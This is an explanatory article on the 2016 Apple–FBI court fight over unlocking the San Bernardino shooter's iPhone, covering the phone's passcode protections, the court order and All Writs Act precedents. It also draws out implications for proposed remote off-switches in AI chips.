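# The Apple–FBI encryption dispute and what it implies for chipmakers asked to build in remote controls

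## The San Bernardino case from the attack to the FBI's withdrawal

The Apple–FBI encryption dispute was a court fight in February and March 2016 over whether the United States government could make Apple write software to help the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) open a locked iPhone. One of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, had used the phone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after six weeks, when an outside firm found another way in. People still cite the dispute when a government wants a company to help it get past the protections on the company's product. Lately they have also cited it in discussions of AI chips, since some lawmakers want chipmakers to build in ways to check a chip's location or switch it off remotely.

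### The attack and the phone

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, shot and killed 14 people, many of them Farook's coworkers, at the Inland Regional Center in San Bernardino. Prosecutors counted 22 injured, though *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, gives 17. Farook and Malik died in a shoot-out with police the same day.

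The next day, FBI agents searched a Lexus that Farook had used and found an iPhone 5c that was switched off. The phone belonged to his employer, the county's Department of Public Health. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016), the agents had a search warrant, and the county also agreed to the search. The dispute was therefore about what Apple had to do to help the FBI read the phone, not whether the FBI had the right to read it.

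Agents also found two of Farook's other phones smashed in a dumpster behind his home. He had left his work phone intact, which was one reason to expect little from it. The U.S. Department of Justice still had reasons to search it. Phone company records showed that Farook had used it to contact Malik between July and November 2015, and online copies of its data showed that he had been in touch with people he later killed.

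The FBI couldn't read the phone's files because they were encrypted, or scrambled so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, could read them. To unscramble its files, an iPhone 5c needed both the user's passcode and a number fused into that particular phone when it was made. Farook's passcode had four digits, so a patient person could in principle have tried all 10,000 possibilities.

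The phone's operating system (iOS, the master program that runs the device) hindered passcode guessing by imposing longer and longer waits after wrong guesses. It also had an optional setting, which the county believed was on, that destroyed the key material after ten wrong guesses in a row and left the files permanently unreadable. The FBI could not load an operating system of its own that lacked these limits, because an iPhone runs only software that carries Apple's digital signature.

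### What the FBI had, and the changed password

Apple had given the FBI some help. In *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), Apple wrote that it had complied with subpoenas and search warrants in the case and had lent engineers to advise the FBI. It had also handed over the data it held, including a backup of the phone from iCloud, its online storage service, but the backups stopped on 19 October 2015, about six weeks before the attack.

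A new backup might have supplied the missing data. Apple had suggested bringing the locked phone within range of a Wi-Fi network it had joined before, so that it would back up to iCloud, where Apple could retrieve the data. But by then someone had changed the iCloud password, so the phone could no longer log in.

Accounts of how that happened differ. A footnote in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016) attributed the change to the phone's owner, the county, "in the hours after the attack", and did not mention the FBI. The FBI's director, James Comey, said more at a congressional hearing on 1 March, published as the House Judiciary Committee's *The Encryption Tightrope* (2016). He called the change "a mistake" and agreed that the county had acted at the FBI's request, but he too placed it within 24 hours of the attack.

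The fullest account came nine days later from the agent who gave the instruction. Pluhar (2016), in *Supplemental Declaration of Christopher Pluhar*, told the court that he had met the county's IT staff on 6 December, four days after the shooting. The county had a system for managing its employees' phones remotely, but nobody had installed the necessary app on Farook's. With it, the county might have been able to open the phone itself, and there would have been no case. The staff could still reset the iCloud password. An Apple lawyer had told Pluhar that Apple had preserved the account, but that there would be a delay of unknown length once a warrant arrived. So he had the staff change the password that day, and they restored the oldest and newest backups onto spare iPhones. This recovered the backed-up data quickly but prevented investigators from getting newer data through iCloud.

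Representative Jerrold Nadler suggested to Comey that the court case would have been unnecessary without the mistake. Comey replied that his experts disagreed, because a backup would never have captured everything on the phone. Pluhar said that iCloud backups generally leave out the keyboard cache, which records recent typing, and that Farook's settings excluded his mail, photos and notes.

Nadler's version is doubtful for another reason. The FBI suspected that Farook had turned automatic backups off. Apple's logs also contained signs that somebody had used the forgotten-password web page on 22 October, three days after the last backup. If Farook had switched backups off, or if nobody had entered the new password on the phone in October, Apple's Wi-Fi suggestion would probably have failed in December anyway. But the backups would also have stopped if the phone simply hadn't been charging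 near a familiar network, so the FBI may well have thrown away a real chance of getting a new one.

### The order and Apple's refusal

On 16 February 2016 federal prosecutors applied *ex parte*, meaning that the judge heard only their side, for an order compelling Apple's help. Sheri Pym, a magistrate judge, signed it the same day. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to give "reasonable technical assistance", which in practice meant writing a special version of its software that would let the FBI guess passcodes quickly and safely. Apple had five business days to object that the burden was unreasonable. The prosecutors relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions.

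Apple answered in a public letter to its customers, dated the same day. It called the software "something we consider too dangerous to create" and described it as a backdoor, a word the government rejected. Apple argued that once such a tool existed, it could be reused on any number of phones. Apple did not claim that the software was impossible to build, and in a Q&A published after prosecutors had replied to the letter, it agreed that it certainly could build it.

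On 19 February, before Apple had formally objected, the prosecutors asked Pym to force the company to comply. The U.S. Department of Justice attributed Apple's refusal to worry about its "business model and public brand marketing strategy", which Apple denied. The prosecutors conceded in a footnote to their motion that a second order was "not legally necessary", which suggests that the motion was aimed partly at the public.

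Apple formally replied on 25 February with a motion asking Pym to vacate (cancel) her order. The BrokeAndBroker.com Blog's *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016) reproduces the motion's introduction. Apple's lawyers argued that no law authorized the order, that the Constitution forbade it, and that Congress should settle the matter. They also predicted that other prosecutors, and then foreign governments, would demand the same tool.

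EPIC's *Apple v. FBI*, a case page by a privacy group that filed a brief for Apple, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and the chipmaker Intel among Apple's supporters. Police and prosecutors' associations backed the government, as did the families of some victims.

On 29 February, in a separate case about another iPhone, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn held that the All Writs Act did not let the government make Apple unlock the phone. The next day, Comey told the House Judiciary Committee that a win in San Bernardino could guide other courts. He also took a question about how China might respond.

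Comey's exchange with Representative Darrell Issa, who had worked in the security business, looks most important in hindsight. Issa asked whether the FBI or its contractors could get in without "an unwilling partner". Comey told the House Judiciary Committee that they could not, because the FBI had "engaged all parts of the U.S. Government" to look for another way to open a 5c running iOS 9 and there was none. When Issa asked whether anyone had tried copying the phone's memory thousands of times, so that investigators could restore a fresh copy whenever they ran short of guesses, Comey didn't know.

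### The government withdraws

Pym had set a hearing for 22 March. The day before, prosecutors asked her to postpone it because an "outside party" might be able to unlock the phone, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Status Report* (2016), filed on 28 March, announced that the government had "successfully accessed the data" and no longer needed Apple's help.

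The US attorney in charge, Eileen Decker, said the decision to end the case rested "solely" on this new access, according to DW's *US unlocks San Bernardino killer's iPhone* (2016). The government was therefore not conceding that Apple had been right about the law. Apple still maintained that the case "should never have been brought," in a statement carried by Courthouse News.

On 29 March, in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, Pym (2016) cancelled her original order and denied both sides' motions as moot, since there was nothing left to decide. She had signed the February order without hearing from Apple and never ruled on Apple's objections. No appeal court ruled on the order. The Brooklyn decision favoured Apple, but a magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The San Bernardino case therefore did not settle what a government may make a manufacturer build.

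### Who opened the phone, and what was on it

The name of the outside party stayed secret for five years, until Ellen Nakashima and Reed Albergotti of the *Washington Post* identified it in April 2021 as Azimuth Security, a small Australian company. IAPP's *Australian firm helped FBI open San Bernardino iPhone* (2021) summarises their report. The Loop's *Who the FBI got to unlock the San Bernardino shooter's iPhone* (2021) quotes the *Post*'s description of a "publicity-shy company" that says it sells only to democratic governments. The *Post* relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but Motherboard's *Hacking Startup 'Azimuth Security' Unlocked the San Bernardino iPhone* confirmed the name with its own source.

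How much the FBI paid is less certain. The Next Web's *We finally know how the FBI unlocked the San Bernardino shooter's iPhone* (2021) puts the price at $900,000, while Techdirt's *Small Australian Company Cracked The San Bernardino Shooter's IPhone For The FBI* gives a range of $900,000 to $1.3 million. Either amount is large for one phone but small relative to the FBI's multi-billion-dollar budget.

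Both outlets also report, secondhand, that the phone produced nothing useful. Even that result would have some use, because Comey had told Congress that the FBI wanted to know whether anybody else was involved, and finding nothing on the phone is some evidence that nobody was. But no sign has emerged of the "critical communications" from around the time of the attack that prosecutors hoped to find.

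### Whether the FBI had tried its own means first

The government had told the court that only Apple could help, but five weeks later somebody else did. This raised the question of whether the FBI had misled the court and Congress.

Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, raised concerns about this internally, and in August 2016 the bureau referred the matter to the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog. In a report published in March 2018, the inspector general cleared the FBI of giving false testimony, finding no evidence that the bureau could open the phone when Comey testified or when prosecutors first went to court. The inspector general was much more critical of how hard the FBI had looked for a way to open it.

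The FBI's Cryptographic and Electronic Analysis Unit, which opened devices, mostly for criminal cases, led the work on Farook's phone. The Remote Operations Unit, in the same division, broke into computers and had classified tools. Its chief believed that long-standing policy barred him from using those tools in criminal cases, and he said that nobody had asked for his help. At a managers' meeting on 11 February 2016, five days before the court application, another manager asked whether anyone had "any kind of solution". The chief then started calling his outside suppliers. He already knew that one of them had a method for this model of phone almost 90 percent finished and had set it aside for other work. He said the supplier moved it to the "front burner" at his request. The supplier came forward with a possible solution on 16 March and demonstrated it to FBI leaders on 20 March.

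Comey told Issa truthfully on 1 March that neither the FBI nor its contractors could open the phone, but by the unit chief's account, a contractor had been working on the last tenth of the problem for about two weeks.

The head of the cryptographic unit told investigators he had been frustrated that the case against Apple could no longer go forward, and that he had asked the colleague who brought in an outside firm why he had done so. Hess feared that the unit head had known of a solution and kept quiet to win a court ruling. The Inspector General did not find that he had, but concluded that his unit had not pursued every option and had asked its partners only what they already had, without checking with the division's trusted suppliers.

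The FBI disputed part of this, saying that the supplier had developed the method on its own initiative, as part of a larger project, and that there had been no delay. That contradicts the testimony of the unit chief who managed the relationship, and two other officials' recollections fit his. The criticism holds even if the FBI is right, because one of its own managers knew that a method was nearly complete. The bureau's leaders and the prosecutors hadn't checked properly and didn't know this when they told a judge, sincerely, that only Apple could help.

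This weakens the government's claim of necessity, but it doesn't prove Apple right about everything. Apple had argued that the only way to keep such a tool out of the wrong hands was never to create it. But a private company was already building a way into the same model of phone to sell to governments, and Apple had no say over who bought it. According to an April 2016 *Guardian* headline in EPIC's list of press coverage, the FBI confirmed that it would not tell Apple how the method worked. By refusing the order, Apple avoided making a tool of its own, but the FBI still got into the phone.

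### Pensacola

A similar dispute arose four years later. On 6 December 2019 a Saudi air force trainee, Mohammed Alshamrani, shot dead three sailors at the naval air station in Pensacola, Florida. He left two locked iPhones. In January 2020 the attorney general, William Barr, publicly called on Apple to help open them. Apple gave investigators data from the gunman's online accounts but again refused to build a way past the lock. In May Barr and the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, announced that the bureau had opened both phones without Apple's help.

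Barr and Wray said the contents of the Pensacola phones showed the gunman's contacts with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, going back well before the attack. Pensacola is therefore a better case for the government than San Bernardino, because investigators waited more than four months for evidence that turned out to be important. It is also a second case in which officials pressed Apple for help and then managed without it. The Justice Department never took Apple to court over the phones, so the question Pym left open remained unresolved.

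## What the court ordered Apple to build

Pym's order of 16 February 2016 required Apple to provide software that would let the FBI guess the passcode to Farook's phone as many times as it needed. It did not require Apple to decrypt the phone's files. Knowing which of the phone's protections were mathematical and which were just rules Apple had written into iOS helps in judging whether the software amounted to a backdoor.

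### How the phone protected its files

The secret number in each iPhone's processor, which Apple calls the UID, is 256 bits long. That allows about 10^77 possible values, far too many for anyone to try. When a user enters a passcode, the phone combines it with the UID in a long calculation to produce the key that unscrambles the files. Someone who copied the scrambled files onto a faster computer would not have the UID and would have to guess it too. On the phone, the chip supplies the UID, so only the passcode has to be guessed. Passcode guesses therefore have to be made "on the device under attack", according to *Passcodes and passwords*, a page in Apple's current security guide.

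Apple also deliberately slowed each guess by making the phone repeat the calculation enough times to take about 80 milliseconds. An owner typing the right code won't notice the delay, but it adds up for someone trying every code. The blogger John Gruber (2016) quoted the same 80-millisecond figure from the edition of the guide that was current when Pym signed the order.

The delays and the erase setting, by contrast, were rules in the software. According to Pluhar's first declaration, which the U.S. Department of Justice attached to its application, the phone imposed no wait for the first four wrong guesses, then one minute after the fifth, five minutes after the sixth, 15 minutes after the seventh and again after the eighth, and an hour after the ninth. Ten wrong guesses therefore took at least 96 minutes. Even if the phone had then kept accepting one guess an hour, 10,000 guesses would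 have taken nearly 14 months.

With the erase setting on, the FBI would have had only ten guesses, which gave it a one in a thousand chance of finding a random four-digit code. Representative Issa suggested to Comey that the FBI get around this limit by copying the phone's memory first, since the copy would still contain the key material that the phone destroyed. The FBI would still have had to make its guesses on the original phone.

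marcan.st's *Untangling iOS PIN Code Security* (2016), a technical explainer written during the dispute, treats the delays and erasure together as a policy, separate from the encryption, and points out that each protection relies on the others. Without the UID, an attacker could copy the files and guess the passcode on a faster machine. Without the policy, an attacker holding the phone could simply work through the codes.

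### Why the FBI needed Apple's signature

The FBI could not remove the delays or the erasure on its own, because the phone ran only software that Apple had signed. Apple signs software with a secret signing key. The phone holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If any part of a signed file is changed, the signature no longer matches. When an iPhone starts up, it checks each piece of software before running it, a process that Apple calls the chain of trust.

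The government complained that Apple had engineered its products to defeat search warrants. Erik Neuenschwander of Apple partly answered this in a statement filed with the *Supplemental Declaration of Nicola T. Hanna* (2016). He accepted the FBI's description of the signing process but said it was ordinary good practice. NIST, the federal standards agency, had endorsed the general approach in draft guidelines in 2012, and more than a billion computers, servers and other devices contained a similar security chip. The National Security Agency had invested heavily in such chips. Signature checks keep out thieves and malicious software as well as the FBI, so their presence is poor evidence that Apple was trying to obstruct the police.

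Apple had sold the phone and the county owned it, but only Apple, as the manufacturer, could change its operating system.

### The order's terms

The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California set three requirements:

1. The software had to bypass or disable the erase setting, whether or not it was on.
2. It had to let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, through the phone's port, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or any other available channel.
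3. It had to add no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware imposed.

Apple could comply by supplying a signed file that ran only in the phone's temporary memory, leaving the installed iOS and Farook's data unchanged. The file had to contain the phone's unique identifier so that it would run only on that phone. Signing made this restriction fairly strong, because anyone who stole the file and changed the identifier would invalidate the signature, and other iPhones would reject the file. Apple itself could change the identifier and sign the file again.

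The order allowed the software to be loaded at either a government facility or an Apple one and did not say who would choose, although prosecutors said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) that it would run "in the security of Apple's corporate headquarters". If Apple's premises were used, Apple had to give the FBI a remote connection for entering its guesses. The order also said Apple could comply by giving the FBI the signed file.

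Prosecutors offered further reassurance in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), writing that Apple could keep the software in its custody throughout and destroy it afterwards. The order never mentions destruction, so it neither prevented nor guaranteed it. Apple could also propose a different technical method if the government agreed, and ask for its reasonable costs.

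### How long the guessing would take

With the delays gone, the 80-millisecond calculation would have been the main limit on the FBI's speed. The table gives the time needed to try every possible code. On average, finding the right one takes half that time.

| Passcode | Possible codes | At 80 milliseconds a guess | At 5 seconds a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes | 14 hours |
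| Six digits | 1,000,000 | 22 hours | 58 days |
| Six lowercase letters and digits | 2,176,782,336 | 5.5 years | 345 years |

A person probably takes about five seconds to type a code and see whether it works. At that rate, electronic entry would have saved the FBI a couple of tedious days at most on a four-digit code like Farook's. Removing the erasure and the delays mattered far more. Yet Apple singled out electronic entry as a "completely new capability", and it had a point for longer codes, because trying every six-digit code by hand would take about 58 days of nonstop typing.

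The five-second column is also relevant to newer phones. By 2016 Apple was selling iPhones with a separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, which the 5c lacked. According to a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, these phones were supposed to wait five seconds between attempts, but Apple's documentation left it unclear whether an attacker would face that delay or one of 80 milliseconds. Apple says that the Secure Enclave on current iPhones also enforces the escalating delays, and that the wait after a ninth wrong guess has grown from one hour to eight. Rewriting iOS alone would therefore no longer remove the escalating delays.

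The software would have been nearly useless against a long random passcode. Adding two more letters or digits to the six-character code in the table raises the search time from 5.5 years to more than 7,000. Apple's letter to customers therefore exaggerated when it warned that the software could potentially "unlock any iPhone in someone's physical possession", though a phone with a four-digit code would have lost nearly all protection.

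### Apple's estimate of the work

In an earlier declaration, filed with Apple's motion of 25 February, Neuenschwander estimated that designing, building, checking and deploying the software would probably take six to ten Apple staff at least two weeks, and likely as many as four. They would spend "a very substantial portion of their time" on it. The team would include engineers from the core operating system group, a quality assurance engineer, a project manager, and someone to write either documentation or tools. emptywheel's *Working Thread, Apple Response* (2016), a blogger's running commentary on the motion, quotes the passage of the motion that relies on this estimate.

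If the engineers worked on nothing else, that comes to between 12 and 40 person-weeks of work. In its reply, the government cited the low end of both ranges, six people for two weeks, and compared it with Apple's workforce of 100,000. Even the high end was small for a company of that size. Fortune (2016) raised a different problem, that a walkout by so few engineers might have given Apple a way not to comply.

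Apple said its figures were uncertain because nobody had done the job before. They remain untested because Pym vacated the order before Apple had to start.

### Was it a backdoor?

Apple called the software a backdoor because the limits on guessing the passcode protected the phone, and the software's only purpose would be to get around them. It told customers that this "would undeniably create a backdoor", whatever the FBI called it. Its lawyers were a little more careful in court, where they wrote that the new operating system was "effectively a 'back door'", as quoted in *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate*. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in a declaration filed with Hanna's that, to his understanding, Apple had never worked with any government to put a backdoor in any product.

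The U.S. Department of Justice replied that the order covered one phone and that the software would not stay on it. It said the order affected only "non-encryption" features. It also argued that switching off the erasure feature gave the FBI no more than any user could get by changing a setting, and that loading the file was no more a hack than an ordinary software update.

Some of these replies are weak. A user has to unlock the phone before changing its settings, and the FBI could not unlock it. The contrast between encryption and other features is technically accurate, but it does little to show that the order was harmless. Without the limits on passcode guesses, encryption behind a four-digit code can be broken in 13 minutes, so in practice those limits provided most of the protection.

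The government's point about the single phone is much stronger. A "backdoor" usually means a way in that a maker builds into its product, so that every customer's device has the weakness. Under this order, every other iPhone would have kept running the same iOS. Their owners would have been worse off only if someone later used the software, or an adapted version, on their phones.

The government said it was asking for "capabilities that Apple has purposefully retained", which was awkward for Apple because it could already load new system software onto a locked iPhone without the owner's passcode. Apple had good reason to keep control of software signing, since it needs to send out security updates. But an owner whose phone accepts new software from Apple while locked is relying on Apple not to write harmful software. If the phone had a backdoor, part of it existed before the FBI asked, and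 Apple lacked the software to use it.

### Four kinds of help

Governments' requests to companies differ widely, though arguments over the word "backdoor" tend to obscure this. The simplest is a request for data that a company already holds, such as Farook's iCloud backup. Complying doesn't change the company's products and gives investigators only what the company could already retrieve.

A government can also ask a company to use an ability it already has to get into a particular device. Apple could extract data from iPhones running systems older than iOS 8 without knowing the passcode. The U.S. Department of Justice said Apple had "routinely" done so for investigators who had a warrant and a court order. Asked whether it had ever unlocked an iPhone for law enforcement, Apple answered "No", then acknowledged the extractions a few lines later. The difference between unlocking a phone and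 extracting its data would have mattered little to the phone's owner. Prosecutors also noted that Apple disputed none of these orders until 2015, when it began to object in the Brooklyn case. Apple therefore resisted using its existing abilities as well as writing new software.

Writing a new tool is a bigger step, because the company has to create an ability it did not have. It can still be one-off assistance, where the company helps with a single device and then owes nothing further.

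The most demanding request is for a standing capability, which the company must keep ready for whatever the government asks next. Britain can require one through a technical capability notice. A remote off switch in an AI chip would also be one.

The 2016 order called for Apple to build a new tool as one-off assistance. The government tried to present this as similar to earlier extractions, in which Apple had used tools it already had. Apple's estimate that the work would take six to ten people several weeks counts against that comparison, because using an existing tool would not take that much work. Apple described the order almost as a demand for a standing capability, because the technique could be used "over and over again". The order did not require a standing capability, but Apple's description was reasonable as a forecast.

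According to a footnote in Apple's motion, the Manhattan district attorney, Cyrus Vance, had 155 to 160 devices he wanted to unlock, and officials in Sacramento had more than 100. If Apple had deleted the software after each use and rewritten it for each of 155 devices, the work would have taken one person about 36 years at Apple's lowest estimate. Practice would have shortened that considerably, but keeping the code and changing the identifier each time would still have been far easier. Apple could therefore have ended up keeping the software ready for future requests, even though no court had ordered it to.

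Deleting the software might not have been practical. Apple's lawyers argued, in a passage that emptywheel quotes, that defendants could challenge the reliability of a tool used to gather evidence against them, so destroying it might wreck a prosecution. Neuenschwander thought truly destroying it was unrealistic, and added that Apple would have to keep records of how it had built the software, which others could use to rebuild it. The lawyers' objection was weak in San Bernardino, where both attackers were dead and a trial would have needed another suspect. It was much stronger for ordinary prosecutions like those in Manhattan, where defendants could demand to see how the police had opened their phones.

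## When the law can make a company help

No law told phone makers to help the police open locked phones, so prosecutors relied on the All Writs Act. The Act lets courts issue writs, or written orders, that are "necessary or appropriate" to their work and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". A judge who has approved a search can sometimes use the Act to make a third party help carry it out. How much help the judge can require depends mostly on a Supreme Court case about a gambling ring's telephones.

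### The New York Telephone test

In March 1976 the FBI was investigating an illegal gambling business in New York City. A federal court let agents put pen registers, which record the numbers a caller dials, on two telephone lines, and ordered the New York Telephone Company to help. The company told the FBI which wires carried the two lines but refused to lease it the spare lines that agents needed to install the devices out of sight. It suggested that agents run their own cables from the gamblers' apartment. They spent four days looking for a way to do that without alerting the gamblers and found none.

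In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the order requiring the company to help the FBI with surveillance. They agreed that courts may not impose "unreasonable burdens" on outsiders, but they thought this one reasonable. Later courts have turned their reasons into a test of closeness, burden and necessity. The company was close enough because gamblers were using its lines to break the law, and because a regulated utility has a duty to serve the public. The burden was light because the FBI would pay and the work took little effort. The company's help was necessary because there was "no conceivable way" to carry out the surveillance without it.

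All of these facts favoured the government, so the ruling gives little guidance on a company for which only some of them hold.

### Applying the test to Apple

Apple argued that it was not a telephone monopoly and had only sold a product. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that long after selling its phones, Apple still controlled them through software signing and received data from them. Judges had also used the All Writs Act to order a landlord and a credit card company to help, so the target didn't have to be a utility.

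The government was right that Apple keeps far more control over its devices than most manufacturers do. But New York Telephone's lines were carrying a crime in progress, and the company knew it. Farook's attack was over, and Apple's control of his phone did not connect Apple to the shooting.

The two sides fought hardest over the burden on Apple. Apple argued that no court had ever used the Act to make a private company build software for the government. Prosecutors had a good answer in *Mountain Bell*, a 1980 decision by the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in California. The court made a telephone company program twelve computers to trace incoming calls, even though the company complained, much as Apple did, about losing key staff and its customers' trust. The same court had set a limit a year earlier, when it refused to make a lumber company let its sawmill workers wear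 a monitoring device. But that device could have caught in the machinery and injured the workers, a danger Apple's employees did not face.

*Mountain Bell* refutes Apple's broadest claim, that a court can never order a company to write code, but it is weaker support for the view that this order was reasonable. In that case, the telephone company's programmers made its computers record where calls came from, which did not undo any protection the company had sold to customers. New York Telephone already used pen registers to check bills and catch fraud, and the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that the devices were "by no means offensive to it". Apple had no use of its own for software that defeats passcodes. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that programming in general isn't offensive to Apple, but by that reasoning a software company could never object to writing any program. The department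 made a stronger argument when it added that the county, Apple's own customer, wanted the phone unlocked.

The parties also disagreed about which burdens to count. Apple wanted Pym to consider the damage to its reputation and the many requests that would follow. Prosecutors wanted her to consider only the few weeks of work in this case. They pointed out that the Supreme Court had done the same in 1977, even though it expected the telephone company to face more orders.

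Apple argued that its help was necessary only if the government had "no conceivable way" to unlock the phone without it. Prosecutors answered that the Act also allows "appropriate" orders, so they did not have to prove that every alternative had failed. They also wrote on 10 March, six days before the outside supplier came forward, that it was in any case "undisputed" that the FBI could not unlock the phone without Apple.

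In the law journal note *All Powerful?*, Zottola (2021) argued that the FBI's request failed the New York Telephone test. The request clearly failed on necessity once an outside supplier had offered the FBI a way into the phone. Before that, Apple could well have lost in California, because the *Mountain Bell* decision bound Magistrate Judge Pym and the government was offering to pay for the work.

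### Congress, speech and due process

Apple argued in its motion that the Act did not let the government "conscript and commandeer" the company, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). It also argued that a court should not give the government a power that Congress had considered and not granted. CALEA, a 1994 law that makes telephone carriers keep their networks open to wiretaps, did not require this kind of help from Apple, and officials had discussed extending it for years without getting a new law.

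The U.S. Department of Justice replied that inaction by Congress proves very little, because legislators may leave a law alone when they think it is already adequate. That was plausible here, since judges had been issuing these orders against Apple for years without objection. Prosecutors also had a precedent in *FTC v. Dean Foods* (1966). The Federal Trade Commission had asked two Congresses in the 1960s for the power to seek court orders halting mergers, and neither acted on the bills, but the Supreme Court let the commission seek such an order under the All Writs Act.

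Apple also relied on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and, within limits, the freedom not to speak. An Apple executive told the press that software code is "protected speech", according to Good Morning America. A federal court had already treated code as speech in the *Bernstein* case, according to EPIC, and found that restrictions on sharing encryption software burdened a computer researcher's rights. Apple argued that writing the software the FBI wanted would force it to express hostility to data security and privacy.

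Prosecutors replied that the order specified what the software had to do but left Apple to decide how to write it, and that nobody outside the company would read the code. Courts also make unwilling witnesses testify every day. The Department of Justice relied most heavily on a 2006 Supreme Court ruling that law schools could be required to host military recruiters whose policies they opposed. The Court had treated hosting as conduct and any effect on speech as incidental. Prosecutors also noted that Apple had once asked a court to make Samsung hand over source code.

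The government had the stronger argument on compelled speech. In the researcher's case, the government was stopping him from sharing his code, whereas the FBI wanted a working tool and did not care what message the code expressed. If every order to change software were compelled speech, a court could hardly make a carmaker fix faulty brake software.

Apple's Fifth Amendment argument was weaker still. The amendment bars the government from taking away liberty without due process of law. Apple said that forcing it to work for the FBI was arbitrary enough to violate this. Prosecutors called the argument "ludicrous" because Apple was in court making its case, and said that no precedent gave a business the right not to develop code.

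### The Brooklyn ruling

Apple's reading of the All Writs Act did persuade one judge. On 29 February 2016, Judge Orenstein refused to make the company open an iPhone belonging to Jun Feng, who had pleaded guilty to a methamphetamine conspiracy (Orenstein, 2016, *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*). Drug agents had seized the phone in June 2014 but waited more than a year to request a search warrant. Feng's plea did not end the dispute, because the government was still looking for his customers and suppliers.

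The phone ran iOS 7, so Apple could extract its data without writing a new operating system. Apple had given such help at least 70 times before. At first it said it would do so again if a court ordered it to, and it supplied technical wording for the order. Orenstein declined to sign without hearing from Apple, and when he asked whether the Act allowed the order, Apple argued that it did not. By the time he ruled, Apple and the government were fighting over about a dozen such requests around the country.

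Orenstein accepted that the order would aid the court's work and was "necessary or appropriate", but he rejected it because he did not think it was "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The government read that last phrase as allowing any order that Congress had not prohibited, explicitly or by implication. Orenstein objected that the phrase would then add nothing. On that reading, he argued, a court could grant a power that every member of Congress had just voted against, as long as no law prohibited it. Judges would in effect be making laws, which the Constitution leaves to Congress.

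Orenstein also noted that on 8 October 2015, the day prosecutors applied for the order, Comey told a Senate committee that the administration would not seek legislation on encryption. He concluded that the government preferred to get the power from judges rather than risk losing an open debate.

The weak point in the ruling is its account of what Congress had decided. Orenstein cited hearings, an FBI draft and an old bill, but no vote against giving courts this power. He also cited three bills from 2015 that would have forbidden such orders, but Congress had not passed those either. The U.S. Department of Justice correctly told Pym that he did not discuss *Dean Foods*. It also told her, incorrectly, that he had not mentioned *Mountain Bell*, which he had cited in a footnote as an ordinary telephone case.

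Orenstein added that Apple would have won under the New York Telephone test as well. Feng had used his own phone to deal drugs, and Apple had declined to help the investigators but had not obstructed them. Prosecutors had stressed that Apple owned the software and only licensed it to Feng. Orenstein replied that more and more products contain licensed software, so this theory would eventually let the government force the makers of almost anything to help it.

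He also considered it a burden on Apple to have to do work it found offensive. To test the limits of the government's position, he asked whether a court could force a drug company that objected to the death penalty to supply drugs for executions. Prosecutors would say only that it depended on the law and the facts.

Orenstein found that the government had contradicted itself about whether Apple's help was necessary. In July 2015, in another case in the same district, the government had said that Homeland Security had a tool for getting past an iPhone's passcode. In Orenstein's case, it said that only Apple could do this safely, because the tool might trigger the phone's erase setting. He decided that he could not rely on either statement.

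The ruling bound no other court. Magistrate judges handle warrants and other preliminary matters under the supervision of district judges. Orenstein called such a decision "plainly not controlling in other cases", though he thought it could have some influence. A week later, the U.S. Department of Justice took the matter to the district judge in *The Government's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Application* (2016). It dropped the request in April because somebody had supplied the passcode, so the district judge never ruled.

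Two law professors, Robert Chesney and Stephen Vladeck, proposed a middle position in a passage quoted by the blogger Durusau. They would let courts make a company exploit weaknesses its software already has, but not create new ones. On that view, the government should have won in Brooklyn, where Apple could already get the data, and Apple should have won in San Bernardino. Their position fits the 1977 case better than either side's theory, because New York Telephone only had to lend the FBI lines it already had.

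### Three kinds of refusal

Apple contested Pym's order, as Pym had expressly allowed, though people often say that it refused to obey a court. In Brooklyn, Apple said that it would comply with a lawful order to open Feng's phone. A company can also obey an order while contesting it. When two courts declined to suspend the order against New York Telephone, the company gave the FBI the lines and continued its appeal.

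Defying an order after losing in court is much more serious, because courts can punish it as contempt. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld contempt sanctions against Lavabit, an email company, for failing to obey an order to hand over an encryption key. The U.S. Department of Justice cited that case in a footnote that reads like a threat. Prosecutors suggested that if Apple would rather not write the software, it could give the FBI the iOS source code and Apple's signing key. That would have left Apple's customers far worse off, since anyone with both could make software that any iPhone would accept. The government withdrew before Apple had to decide whether to risk contempt.

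A company can also design a product so that the company itself cannot comply. Apple took a step toward this in September 2014 with iOS 8, which tied much more of a phone's data to the owner's passcode. It told customers that it was "not technically feasible for us to respond to government warrants" for data on locked phones. That was true of the extraction method Apple had used until then, but the San Bernardino order showed that another method remained. Apple later stopped saying that it could not extract the data and said instead that it "will not" do so.

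In December 2022 Apple extended the same approach to iCloud with Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most of a customer's data, including phone backups, with keys Apple does not hold. If Farook had had this setting and turned it on, Apple would have had no readable backup to give investigators.

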